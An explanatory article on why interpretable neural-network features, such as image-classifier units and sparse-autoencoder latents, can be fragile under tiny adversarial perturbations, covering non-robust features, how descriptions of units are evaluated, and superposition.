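# Interpretable but fragile features, and what fragility means for explanations

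## What an interpretable feature is and what makes one fragile

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one new number. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, have found that many of those numbers track things people can name. For example, one unit in an image classifier responds to dog heads and another to airplanes. But the same numbers can change sharply when an image changes so slightly that people barely notice. Researchers disagree about what this sensitivity means for describing the units by those names.

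Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, is a clear example of an interpretable but fragile feature. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through the network. The 500 that drew the strongest response from the unit had a bird's head in common. The group then made ten altered copies of every photograph by adding noise too faint to see, computed to make classifiers assign a particular wrong label. Unit 147 responded strongly to altered pictures of many different objects, most of which the network now misclassified as birds, but it did not respond to altered pictures of real birds.

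On ordinary photographs, "bird head" predicts what the unit does. On the altered ones, the unit can respond when there is no bird head and fail to respond when there is one. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units do not truly detect objects, only patches that help identify a class. Whether that follows depends on what a description of a unit is meant to predict, and for which inputs.

### Features and what carries them

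*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a description of any single number that a network computes from its input. Such a number is a feature, and r(x) is its value, or response, on the input x.

The simplest way to represent a feature is with one unit, but many units respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper therefore treats directions, not single units, as the basic way to represent features. If h(x) is the list of all unit outputs in a layer, a direction is a list of weights w of the same length, and the feature is the weighted sum r(x) = w·h(x). A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

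The usual tool for finding useful directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activity of one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activity h into a usually much longer list of numbers, z = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc), where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets and φ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activity from the few entries that remain, as ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Training keeps the reconstruction error small while limiting the number or size of the active entries, so that each input is represented as a sum of a few entries from a long list. These entries are called latents, and each one is a feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activity from a 512-unit layer in a small language model. Their largest SAE had 131,072 latents.

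Nothing in that training refers to birds or any other concept. The labels come afterwards, typically from an automatic summary of the inputs on which a latent is active, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) explain in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. The original model still computes from h and normally does not use z, so what a latent indicates can differ from what the model is doing.

### How researchers test a description

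A description is the human wording for a feature, as distinct from a class label, which is the category of an input. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a version of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars. Unit 150 of the last convolutional layer came to respond to airplanes, even though no label in the training data named them.

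The easiest way to test a feature's description is to collect the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and ask people whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show with a toy example how this misleads. Suppose a unit that responds only to pets is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It responds to the dogs and the cat, which are all animals, so "animal" scores as perfectly as "pet". The raters never see the bear, monkey and flamingo, which would expose the mistake. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found a related problem in the SAE latents of vision models. When categories were very similar, it was unclear from the top images what a latent stood for. The group learned more by raising or lowering the latent and decoding the result into a picture.

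Held-out prediction asks more of a description, because it has to say how the feature will respond to new inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the version that OpenAI introduced in 2023. The language model GPT-4 received five text excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) that strongly activated a unit, and wrote a description. GPT-4 then had to predict, from the description alone, the unit's response to each token of other text on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which *NeuronScope* (2026) writes as

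Score(E, D) = Corr(â(E; D), a(D)),

where E is the description, D a set of inputs kept apart for testing, â the predictions and a the true responses. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units in the language model GPT-2 XL reached 0.8. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies the same procedure to SAE latents.

An interpretable feature is one whose description predicts its response well on the inputs used to test it. This is a matter of degree. Bau and colleagues used a threshold on unit 150 to separate airplanes from other objects in photographs the network had not trained on, and got 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That is good for a unit nobody trained to detect airplanes, but it still means many errors on ordinary photographs.

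Researchers intervene on a feature to test whether the network uses it in the way its description suggests, which prediction alone cannot show. Ablation sets a feature to zero, and steering forces it to a chosen value. In Bau and colleagues' network, the four units that mattered most to the scene class "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% when the researchers set those four units, out of 512, to zero. Removing the top twenty brought it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy across all scenes hardly changed. The researchers also increased the values of twenty "door" units in a network that generates pictures of churches. New doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited the location, but almost never in trees or the sky.

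Researchers can also intervene on the input. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matching latents changed in the right direction. They did this because a latent that correlates with stripes may be responding to something else that tends to occur with them.

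None of these methods tests for fragility, which concerns input changes that leave in place what the feature's description names. Strongest examples and held-out prediction rely on ordinary inputs, and even a huge photograph collection covers very little of the space of possible images. Each photograph has countless near-copies that no camera ever produced, and the feature's response can vary widely among them even when the correlation computed over the photographs is excellent. Ablation and steering change the feature, not the input. Klotz and colleagues do change the input, but they change the very thing the description names.

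The curve detectors of InceptionV1 show that a feature can pass thorough tests of interpretability and still be fragile. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying a family of ten units for *Curve Detectors*. They hand-labelled more than 800 images, drew artificial curves of every orientation, and argued that the units respond to curves themselves, across a wide range of sizes, colours and textures, with no meaningful second function. Some of the drawings raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average. Yet barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature shifted responses by several standard deviations, and *Curve Detectors* calls the units "fragile and non-robust". Some of that shift is consistent with the description, because each unit is described as preferring one orientation and even a slight rotation changes the curve's orientation. A cleaner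 test has to hold the described property fixed and measure the size of the change.

### Perturbations, budgets and sensitivity

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, and a budget ε is the largest size it may have. Two common measures of size for images are the L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity size, which is the largest change to any single value. Under an L2 budget, a perturbation can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them, while under an L-infinity budget it can change every value, but none by more than ε.

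Classifiers often take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, for a total of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, which has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every value by 2/255, two steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file, has an L2 size of (2/255) × √150,528, or about 3.04.

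| Change to a 224×224×3 image | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.004 | 1.52 |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 3.04 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Every value by 32/255 | 0.125 | 48.7 |

An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested whether people can see changes of this size. Fifty people saw two images one after the other, for a tenth of a second each, and reported whether they were identical. At an L2 size of 1 they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that people can't see the changes at a glance, though they might do better with longer, side-by-side viewing.

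The direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size. A random perturbation is noise of a given size, while a worst-case perturbation is the one within the budget that changes the response most. In an artificial network, researchers search for the worst case by computing how the response depends on each pixel value, taking a small step in the direction that raises (or lowers) the response fastest, pulling the result back inside the budget, and repeating. Guo and colleagues ran this search from 100 random starting points per unit, with 250 steps each. With 150,528 values to vary, random noise is very unlikely to come near the worst case. Even a careful search can miss the true maximum, so a measured sensitivity is a lower bound.

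Guo and colleagues needed a scale that would fit both network units and the neurons they recorded in monkeys. Their normalised sensitivity is

s(ε) = E_x[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ.

A unit's normalised sensitivity is the largest change in its response that any perturbation of an image x within the budget can produce, averaged over images (E_x) and divided by σ, the standard deviation of its responses to unperturbed images. Dividing by σ removes the units of measurement, so a neuron's spikes per second can be compared with the arbitrary numbers of a network. If a unit's responses have a standard deviation of 2 and worst-case perturbations move them by 6 on average, its normalised sensitivity is 3.

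The measure needs care with features that are rarely active, as SAE latents are by design. A latent that takes the value 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Switching it on therefore counts as a change of about 32 standard deviations, even though 1 is its normal value when active.

A feature is fragile if a small perturbation can change its response by a large part of its normal range without changing the thing the feature is described as detecting. The last condition is needed because a large enough perturbation can add a bird to an image, and a bird-head unit should then respond.

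Text can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts as pixels can, so studies of language models measure the size of a change by counting edits. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) allow a change of one token, and Ladner and Althoff's mildest setting swaps one word for a dictionary synonym. Neither rule guarantees that the meaning stays the same, because one token can negate a sentence and a synonym may match the wrong sense of a word.

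### Three findings that share a name

People call a network or its features fragile when a feature's response changes, as unit 147's did, when the model's output changes, or when an explanation changes but the output doesn't. As an example of the second kind, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named inputs perturbed so that a network misclassifies them "adversarial examples", and reported that images perturbed for one network are often misclassified by others with different layers or training data. The third kind occurs with attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which researchers manipulated these maps without changing the prediction. Li and colleagues report that they could similarly alter SAE latents while the language model's own activity hardly changed.

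Changes in a feature and changes in the model's output often occur together. Bau and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a ski resort so that their classifier called it a bedroom, though the two versions looked the same. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, people's heads and sofas in places where the picture showed none of these. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones that mattered most to the original class and the target class. Some internal change is inevitable, because the output depends on the input only through the layers in between and cannot change unless activity in each of those layers changes. But one unit can change a lot while the rest of its layer keeps the classification the same.

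SAE latents are the hardest to sort, because each latent is both a feature and part of an explanation. If a paraphrase switches some latents off and others on, the model's computation may have changed, or it may have stayed much the same while the SAE represented it poorly. Ladner and Althoff found that swapping a single word for a synonym changed the SAE latents they read from GPT-2 considerably, but 21% of those swaps also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction. Researchers therefore need to measure changes in the model, as well as count changed latents, to distinguish a poor SAE from a fragile model.

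## How a detector of a real pattern can be moved by a tiny change

The simplest detector is a weighted sum of pixel values, and a few lines of algebra give its exact sensitivity. The same algebra shows how a detector can track a real pattern across ordinary photographs and still change its output a lot when someone alters a photograph too slightly to see.

### The arithmetic of a linear detector

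Suppose a detector's response to an image x with 150,528 values is r = w·x, where w is a list of 150,528 weights. We can fix the length of w at 1, meaning that the squares of the weights add up to 1, because doubling every weight would double every response without changing what the detector picks out. Adding a perturbation δ to any image changes the response by w·δ.

Under an L2 budget ε, the response can change by at most ε. The worst-case perturbation is δ = εw, which changes the response by w·δ = ε‖w‖² = ε because w has unit length.

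Under an L-infinity budget η, the worst-case change raises each value with a positive weight by η and lowers each value with a negative weight by η, which changes the response by η times the sum of |w|. That sum is 1 when only one value has a nonzero weight. It is largest, at about 388, when all the weights have the same size, 1/√150,528 or about 1/388. So a change of two brightness steps per value (η = 2/255) can change the response of a detector with equal-sized weights by 388 × 2/255, or about 3.04.

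A random perturbation of L2 size ε typically changes r by only ε/388, because a random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions is almost at right angles to w. Random noise would need an L2 size of about 388, the same as changing a black image to white, to move r as much as a worst-case perturbation of size 1. A detector can therefore look stable in tests with random noise and still be sensitive to a small worst-case perturbation.

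Whether a shift of ε in a detector's response is large depends on how much that response varies between images. In an example with made-up but plausible numbers, a brightness detector has equal weights of 1/388, so its response is 388 times the average value of the image. If that average varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the response has a standard deviation of about 58. A perturbation of L2 size 1 moves the response by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

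A checkerboard detector has weights of equal size, with opposite signs on neighbouring pixels. It measures how closely the image resembles a checkerboard with one-pixel squares. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, so their contributions mostly cancel. If the difference between the average pixel values on the two sets of squares has a standard deviation of 0.001, the response has a standard deviation of about 0.19. A perturbation of the same size now moves the response by more than 5 standard deviations.

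Both detectors respond to a real pattern, and the worst-case perturbation moves both by 1. They differ only in σ, the spread of their outputs on natural images. For any linear detector with a weight vector of length 1, the normalised sensitivity under an L2 budget of ε is ε/σ. A detector is fragile when σ is small because so much of its weight lies along directions in which natural images vary little.

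A detector can have most of its weight on the checkerboard pattern and still track something recognisable. Suppose its weights are 0.01 times the brightness weights plus 0.99995 times the checkerboard weights, which again gives a list of length 1. Brightness varies so much more between photographs that it dominates the response despite its small weight. If the two patterns vary independently, the response has a standard deviation of about 0.61 and a correlation of 0.95 with brightness. Someone who described this detector as responding to bright images would therefore predict its behaviour on new photographs very well. Yet adding a faint checkerboard that changes each value by two thirds of a brightness step moves the response by 1.6 standard deviations and leaves the average brightness unchanged.

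### Why training favours faint patterns

Training can produce such weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) works through a simple case in which images of two classes scatter around opposite averages, +μ and −μ, with the same spread. When the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives direction i the weight μ_i/σ_i², where σ_i is the standard deviation within a class. Dividing by the variance favours directions in which images within a class vary little.

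Suppose the brightness response averages 10 for one class and −10 for the other, while the checkerboard response averages 0.05 and −0.05. The standard deviations are 58 for brightness and 0.19 for the checkerboard, so the checkerboard separates the classes a little better. The formula gives it more than 400 times the weight. Moving the brightness response from one class average to the other takes a perturbation of L2 size 20, while moving the checkerboard response takes one of only 0.1.

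Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, this vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. In the same model, adversarial training counteracts the vulnerability by treating the data as if they varied more in each direction than they do.

Experiments on real networks only partly support the account. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) added faint signals to training images along the directions in which the images varied least. Networks trained on the altered images became vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations. This shows that low-variance directions are enough to cause the problem, but not that they cause it in unaltered photographs. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) comes closer to the natural case.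 It found that adversarial perturbations mostly avoided the directions of highest variance, as the account predicts. But individual directions of intermediate variance contributed more than those of the lowest variance, so the one-pixel checkerboard is an extreme example.

Networks also seem to classify using the same directions that make them fragile. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes an experiment in which researchers kept only the part of each test image that lay along the main directions of a collection of adversarial perturbations, and accuracy barely changed.

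Deep networks are not linear, but near any one image a small perturbation δ changes a unit's response by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the response changes with each pixel value. The gradient takes the place of w, but it differs from image to image. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that less linear classifiers are not more robust, so linearity by itself does not explain the fragility.

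### Useful features, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues turned this picture into definitions that much later work has borrowed. They take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature f to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

so that it correlates with the class label on average. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

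E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

so that it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above 0 and fails the second for every γ of 0 or more.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the worst perturbation within an L2 budget of ε lowers a linear feature's usefulness by ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the data along the feature's direction. With a budget of 1, the brightness detector in the paper's example keeps nearly all of its usefulness of about 0.17. The checkerboard detector's usefulness falls from about 0.26 to about −4.9, so a perturbation can make it strongly indicate the wrong class.

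A feature can be fragile without being non-robust. Suppose a perturbation can move two linear features by 0.6 standard deviations each, and their usefulness is 0.5 and 0.9. Both are equally fragile, but only the first is non-robust, because the shift exceeds its usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues define these terms by the evidence a feature gives for a class label, whether or not anyone can describe the feature in words.

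### Learning from labels that look wrong

The group's best-known experiment tests whether the patterns that perturbations alter help to classify ordinary photographs. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The researchers trained a network in the usual way, then perturbed each training image until the network assigned it a chosen wrong class. They limited each perturbation to an L2 size of 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness steps per value when spread evenly. They then relabelled each perturbed image with its wrong class, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

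To a person, the pictures in the new training set look mislabelled. Yet when the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the untouched test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a version of the photograph collection ImageNet regrouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

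Even with random relabelling, however, a perturbation towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something plainly cat-like, and a new network could learn from that trace because the visible content no longer predicts the label. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images, using only ten linear features that provably resist small perturbations. The classifier got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the figure for the regrouped ImageNet. The leaked cues look more important when compared with the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since richer features might pick up more.

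A second version of the experiment closes the loophole by shifting every class's label to the next one in a fixed order, so that all the cats are labelled "deer". Visible content still predicts the new label in training, but a network that relied on it would label test cats as deer and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% and gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of test images. A classifier trained on this version using Goh's robust features reached 6.81%, below chance, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

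Ilyas and colleagues ran a control with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. The new network then followed the visible content, with 65.5% of its answers matching the shifted labels and 5.8% matching the true ones.

Another of their experiments filters the training images. For each training image, the researchers altered a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activity in a trained network's last layer before the output, then gave it the training image's label. This keeps the patterns that the network uses and makes the rest uninformative. When they used an ordinary network for this, the altered images still looked mostly like the random images they started from. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

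| Training images | Training method | No perturbation | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on suitably filtered images thus gives a fairly robust network, so the fragility comes partly from the images and partly from the training method. But the filtering does not remove every non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments and got 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with the fixed shift. Its network trained on filtered images had some robustness at an L-infinity budget of 3/255 (42.2%) but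 almost none at 8/255 (2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training). Most of the successful perturbations at 8/255 appeared to exploit non-robust features, which the network had evidently learned from the filtered images.

### Two ways to build a fragile feature

To see what a useful, non-robust feature looks like, Goh searched among linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He started with the directions along which the images vary, ordered from most variation to least. None was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained directions were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful.

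He then built such features in two ways. One is an ensemble, the sum of all the directions below some level of robustness, each given the sign that makes it agree with the label. Each direction contributes almost nothing, but together they predict the label, and a perturbation can push all of them at once.

The other is contamination. Goh blended one robust, useful direction with one non-robust, useless direction,

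(1 − α)·a_non-robust + α·a_robust,

and rescaled the result. The blend is useful because of its robust part and non-robust because of the other. He considered this a flaw in the definition, since the fragile part has nothing to do with the task.

The mixed brightness detector has this structure, and it shows how a recognisable feature can have a fragile component. A unit that detects dog heads may have weights that fit dog heads plus a residue along directions in which photographs hardly vary. The residue contributes little on ordinary photographs, so the description "dog head detector" predicts the unit's response well. A computed perturbation changes the response through the residue without altering the dog. The unit is equally fragile whether the residue picks up faint evidence for dogs, as in the ensemble, or nothing useful, as in contamination.

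Theoretical work suggests that ordinary training leaves residues of this kind. According to a theorem in *Feature Purification* (2020), the weights of an ordinarily trained network contain small "dense mixtures" of many patterns, and adversarial training removes them with only local changes to the weights. (Features that share neurons disturb one another in a related way.)

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that their definition allows contamination but argued that contamination cannot explain the fixed-shift experiment. If the fragile part were useless, perturbations would flip only that part. The robust part would still point to the original class, so a new network would connect it with the wrong label, and accuracy on untouched photographs would collapse. Accuracy did not collapse, which is a good argument that useful non-robust features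 exist. It does not show that the fragile part of any particular unit is useful, and contamination may still be common among individual features.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found perturbations that fool a network without altering any pattern that another network could learn from. He trained ten more copies of the target network from different random starts and searched for perturbations that made the target choose a given wrong class while the ten copies still chose the right one. These fooled the target more than 98% of the time. When the perturbations were limited in L2 norm, they fooled a newly trained network into the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary perturbations.

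Nakkiran repeated the fixed-shift experiment with his perturbations. The new network gave the correct label on 2.8% of test images and the shifted label on 70.8%, as one would expect if it could learn only from visible content. With ordinary perturbations, it gave the correct label on 33.2% and the shifted label on 27.3%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues, because he used an L2 budget of 2.5, five times theirs. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ordinary perturbations gave 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted labels, which means that the network relied more on the visible patterns. How much a new network relies on invisible rather than visible patterns evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

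He also built a toy problem whose data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. A deep network trained on 10,000 such images until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised anything. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in CIFAR and other real collections and identified them as one cause of vulnerability, though removing them did not make networks robust.

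Engstrom and colleagues replied that they did not mean to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that fixing a network's errors will not remove the vulnerability so long as some of it comes from patterns that really predict the label. They also took Nakkiran's result as support. In their own data, network designs that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with the original network's perturbations. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations fitted the same trend, since networks learned nothing from them.

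Nakkiran objected to the definition itself, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. If so, the definition describes the chosen function as much as the images. This is a problem for interpretability because two features can respond identically to every natural image, and so score the same in any test on natural images, even though only one is fragile.

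A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), questions how useful the non-robust patterns are. The group trained networks on filtered images with methods that do not use class labels, such as filling in masked parts of a picture. They scored each network by its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust images scored 0.645 with ordinary supervised training but only 0.134 with the worst of the four methods tested. Robust images never scored below 0.672. The group concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may well be right, but a supervised classifier had produced the images, so the images contained what supervised classifiers use. Any explanation of such a classifier still has to account for its shortcuts.

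### Separating patterns from errors

Crawford and colleagues tried to distinguish the two sources of vulnerability for individual perturbations. They trained four extra copies of a network from different starting points and measured how much the copies' average output changed between the original and the perturbed image. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between unperturbed images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies' output also shifts to the other class, so the perturbation probably altered a pattern in the data. A score near 0 means the perturbation relied on an error specific to the attacked network.

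For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.1 fell steeply as the budget grew.

| L-infinity budget | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations thus mostly exploit one network's errors, while larger ones mostly alter patterns that other networks use too. A second test, in which the researchers applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to perturbed images, supports this. Ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95.1% of the time, but those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9%, and the network usually returned to the right answer. One weakness of the score is that copies with the same design and training data might share errors as well as patterns. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between errors and patterns.

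*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extended the relabelling experiment to five kinds of medical image. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The group used random target classes, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found. Their comparison of normal and adversarial training avoids that problem. On tissue slides, the normally trained network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the test images were degraded by blurring, noise, compression and similar damage, the normally trained network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. Non-robust patterns seem to help on images from the same source but hurt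 when image quality changes.

The harm can appear even in unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard network was wrong and the other right on 2,140 of them, or 4.28%. Removing fine detail from those pictures raised the standard network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%. Part of that recovery may just reflect borderline cases, because the network had started with every picture wrong and any disturbance could only raise its score. When the researchers added the fine detail from these photographs to others, the wrong answer transferred only 0.17% of the time. An added pattern has the same effect on a linear detector whatever the image, but here the effect depended almost entirely on the rest of the picture.

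### Can an explanation be both meaningful and faithful?

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations "that are both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". This follows if standard networks rely on non-robust features, if people cannot understand those features, and if a faithful explanation has to include everything a network relies on.

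There is good evidence that the original network relies on non-robust patterns, but it is uncertain how much. The fixed-shift experiment shows that these patterns are enough to train a new network to 43.7% accuracy. It does not show how much of the original network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them.

The claim that people cannot understand non-robust features is weaker. The experiments show that people do not see the patterns at the strength at which they occur, which is as much a fact about eyesight as about understanding. Anyone can understand a description of a checkerboard with a strength of two thirds of a brightness step, even though nobody can see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, raises the possibility that people lack the visual acuity to see such patterns, or that they cannot grasp patterns distributed over a whole image.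 Amplifying a pattern would help only if the problem is acuity.

Some perturbations become recognisable after processing. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) combined perturbations from many networks to reduce the noise, and information that people could recognise emerged. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) likewise argues that noise and incompleteness hide such information. These results do not settle whether non-robust features are recognisable, since the recognisable part may consist of weak robust cues, like those Goh found, with the non-robust remainder as obscure as before.

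The conclusion goes furthest beyond the evidence in requiring explanations to be complete. An explanation can be faithful about one feature, or about ordinary photographs, without accounting for everything the network does. Even a complete explanation is sometimes easy to give. The mixed detector is fragile, but "mostly brightness, plus a very strong response to a one-pixel checkerboard" describes it exactly and is meaningful to people. Deep networks are harder to explain because the direction that moves a unit most can differ for every image, and no one has a short phrase for thousands of directions. The difficulty is the length of the description and the lack of words for it, and the relabelling experiments do not show that this cannot be solved.

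A narrower warning from Ilyas and colleagues holds up better. Some methods make explanations easier to read by favouring natural-looking pictures and suppressing patterns that look like noise. If the network uses those patterns, the explanation leaves out part of what the network does.

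## How features that share neurons disturb one another

Fragility can come from faint patterns in a feature's own weights, and it may also come from the way a layer stores many features at once. A layer with n units has at most n directions at right angles to one another, and networks often need more. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, scores 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

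In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Researchers proposed it to explain why some units respond to several unrelated things. Because of this overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, and a perturbation might exploit this.

### How sparse features share dimensions

Suppose a layer stores m features with values f_1 to f_m, and gives each one a direction w_i of length 1 in n dimensions. The layer's activity is the sum h = f_1·w_1 + … + f_m·w_m. The simplest way to read feature j back is to project the activity onto its direction:

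r_j = w_j·h = f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i (w_j·w_i).

The first term is the stored value. The second is interference, the part of the response that comes from other features whose directions overlap with w_j. If all the directions are at right angles, every overlap w_j·w_i is zero and the readout is exact.

Overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Two features can even share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2. When only one of them is active, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f_1 from h and f_2 from −h. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this readout recovers nearly all the variance of both features as they become rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half of it.

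Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The table shows what happens when the active features all have the value 1.

| Active features | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

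If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, the other features are inactive about 90% of the time that feature 1 is active. Feature 1's readout after the ReLU correlates with its stored value at 0.99, so a description that predicted the stored value would also predict the readout almost perfectly.

Networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

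### How much more sensitive a shared feature is

In the three-feature example, the readout of feature 1 before the ReLU is r_1 = f_1 − 0.5·f_2 − 0.5·f_3. This is a linear detector whose weight vector, (1, −0.5, −0.5), has length √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.22. A perturbation of L2 size ε in the feature values can move the readout by up to 1.22ε, compared with ε for a feature that has a dimension to itself. The ReLU does not reduce this change while the readout is positive.

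The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let W be the matrix whose columns w_1, …, w_m are the feature directions, and let f be the vector of feature values. The readout of feature j is w_jᵀWf, and its sensitivity is the length of w_jᵀW, whose square is w_jᵀ(WWᵀ)w_j.

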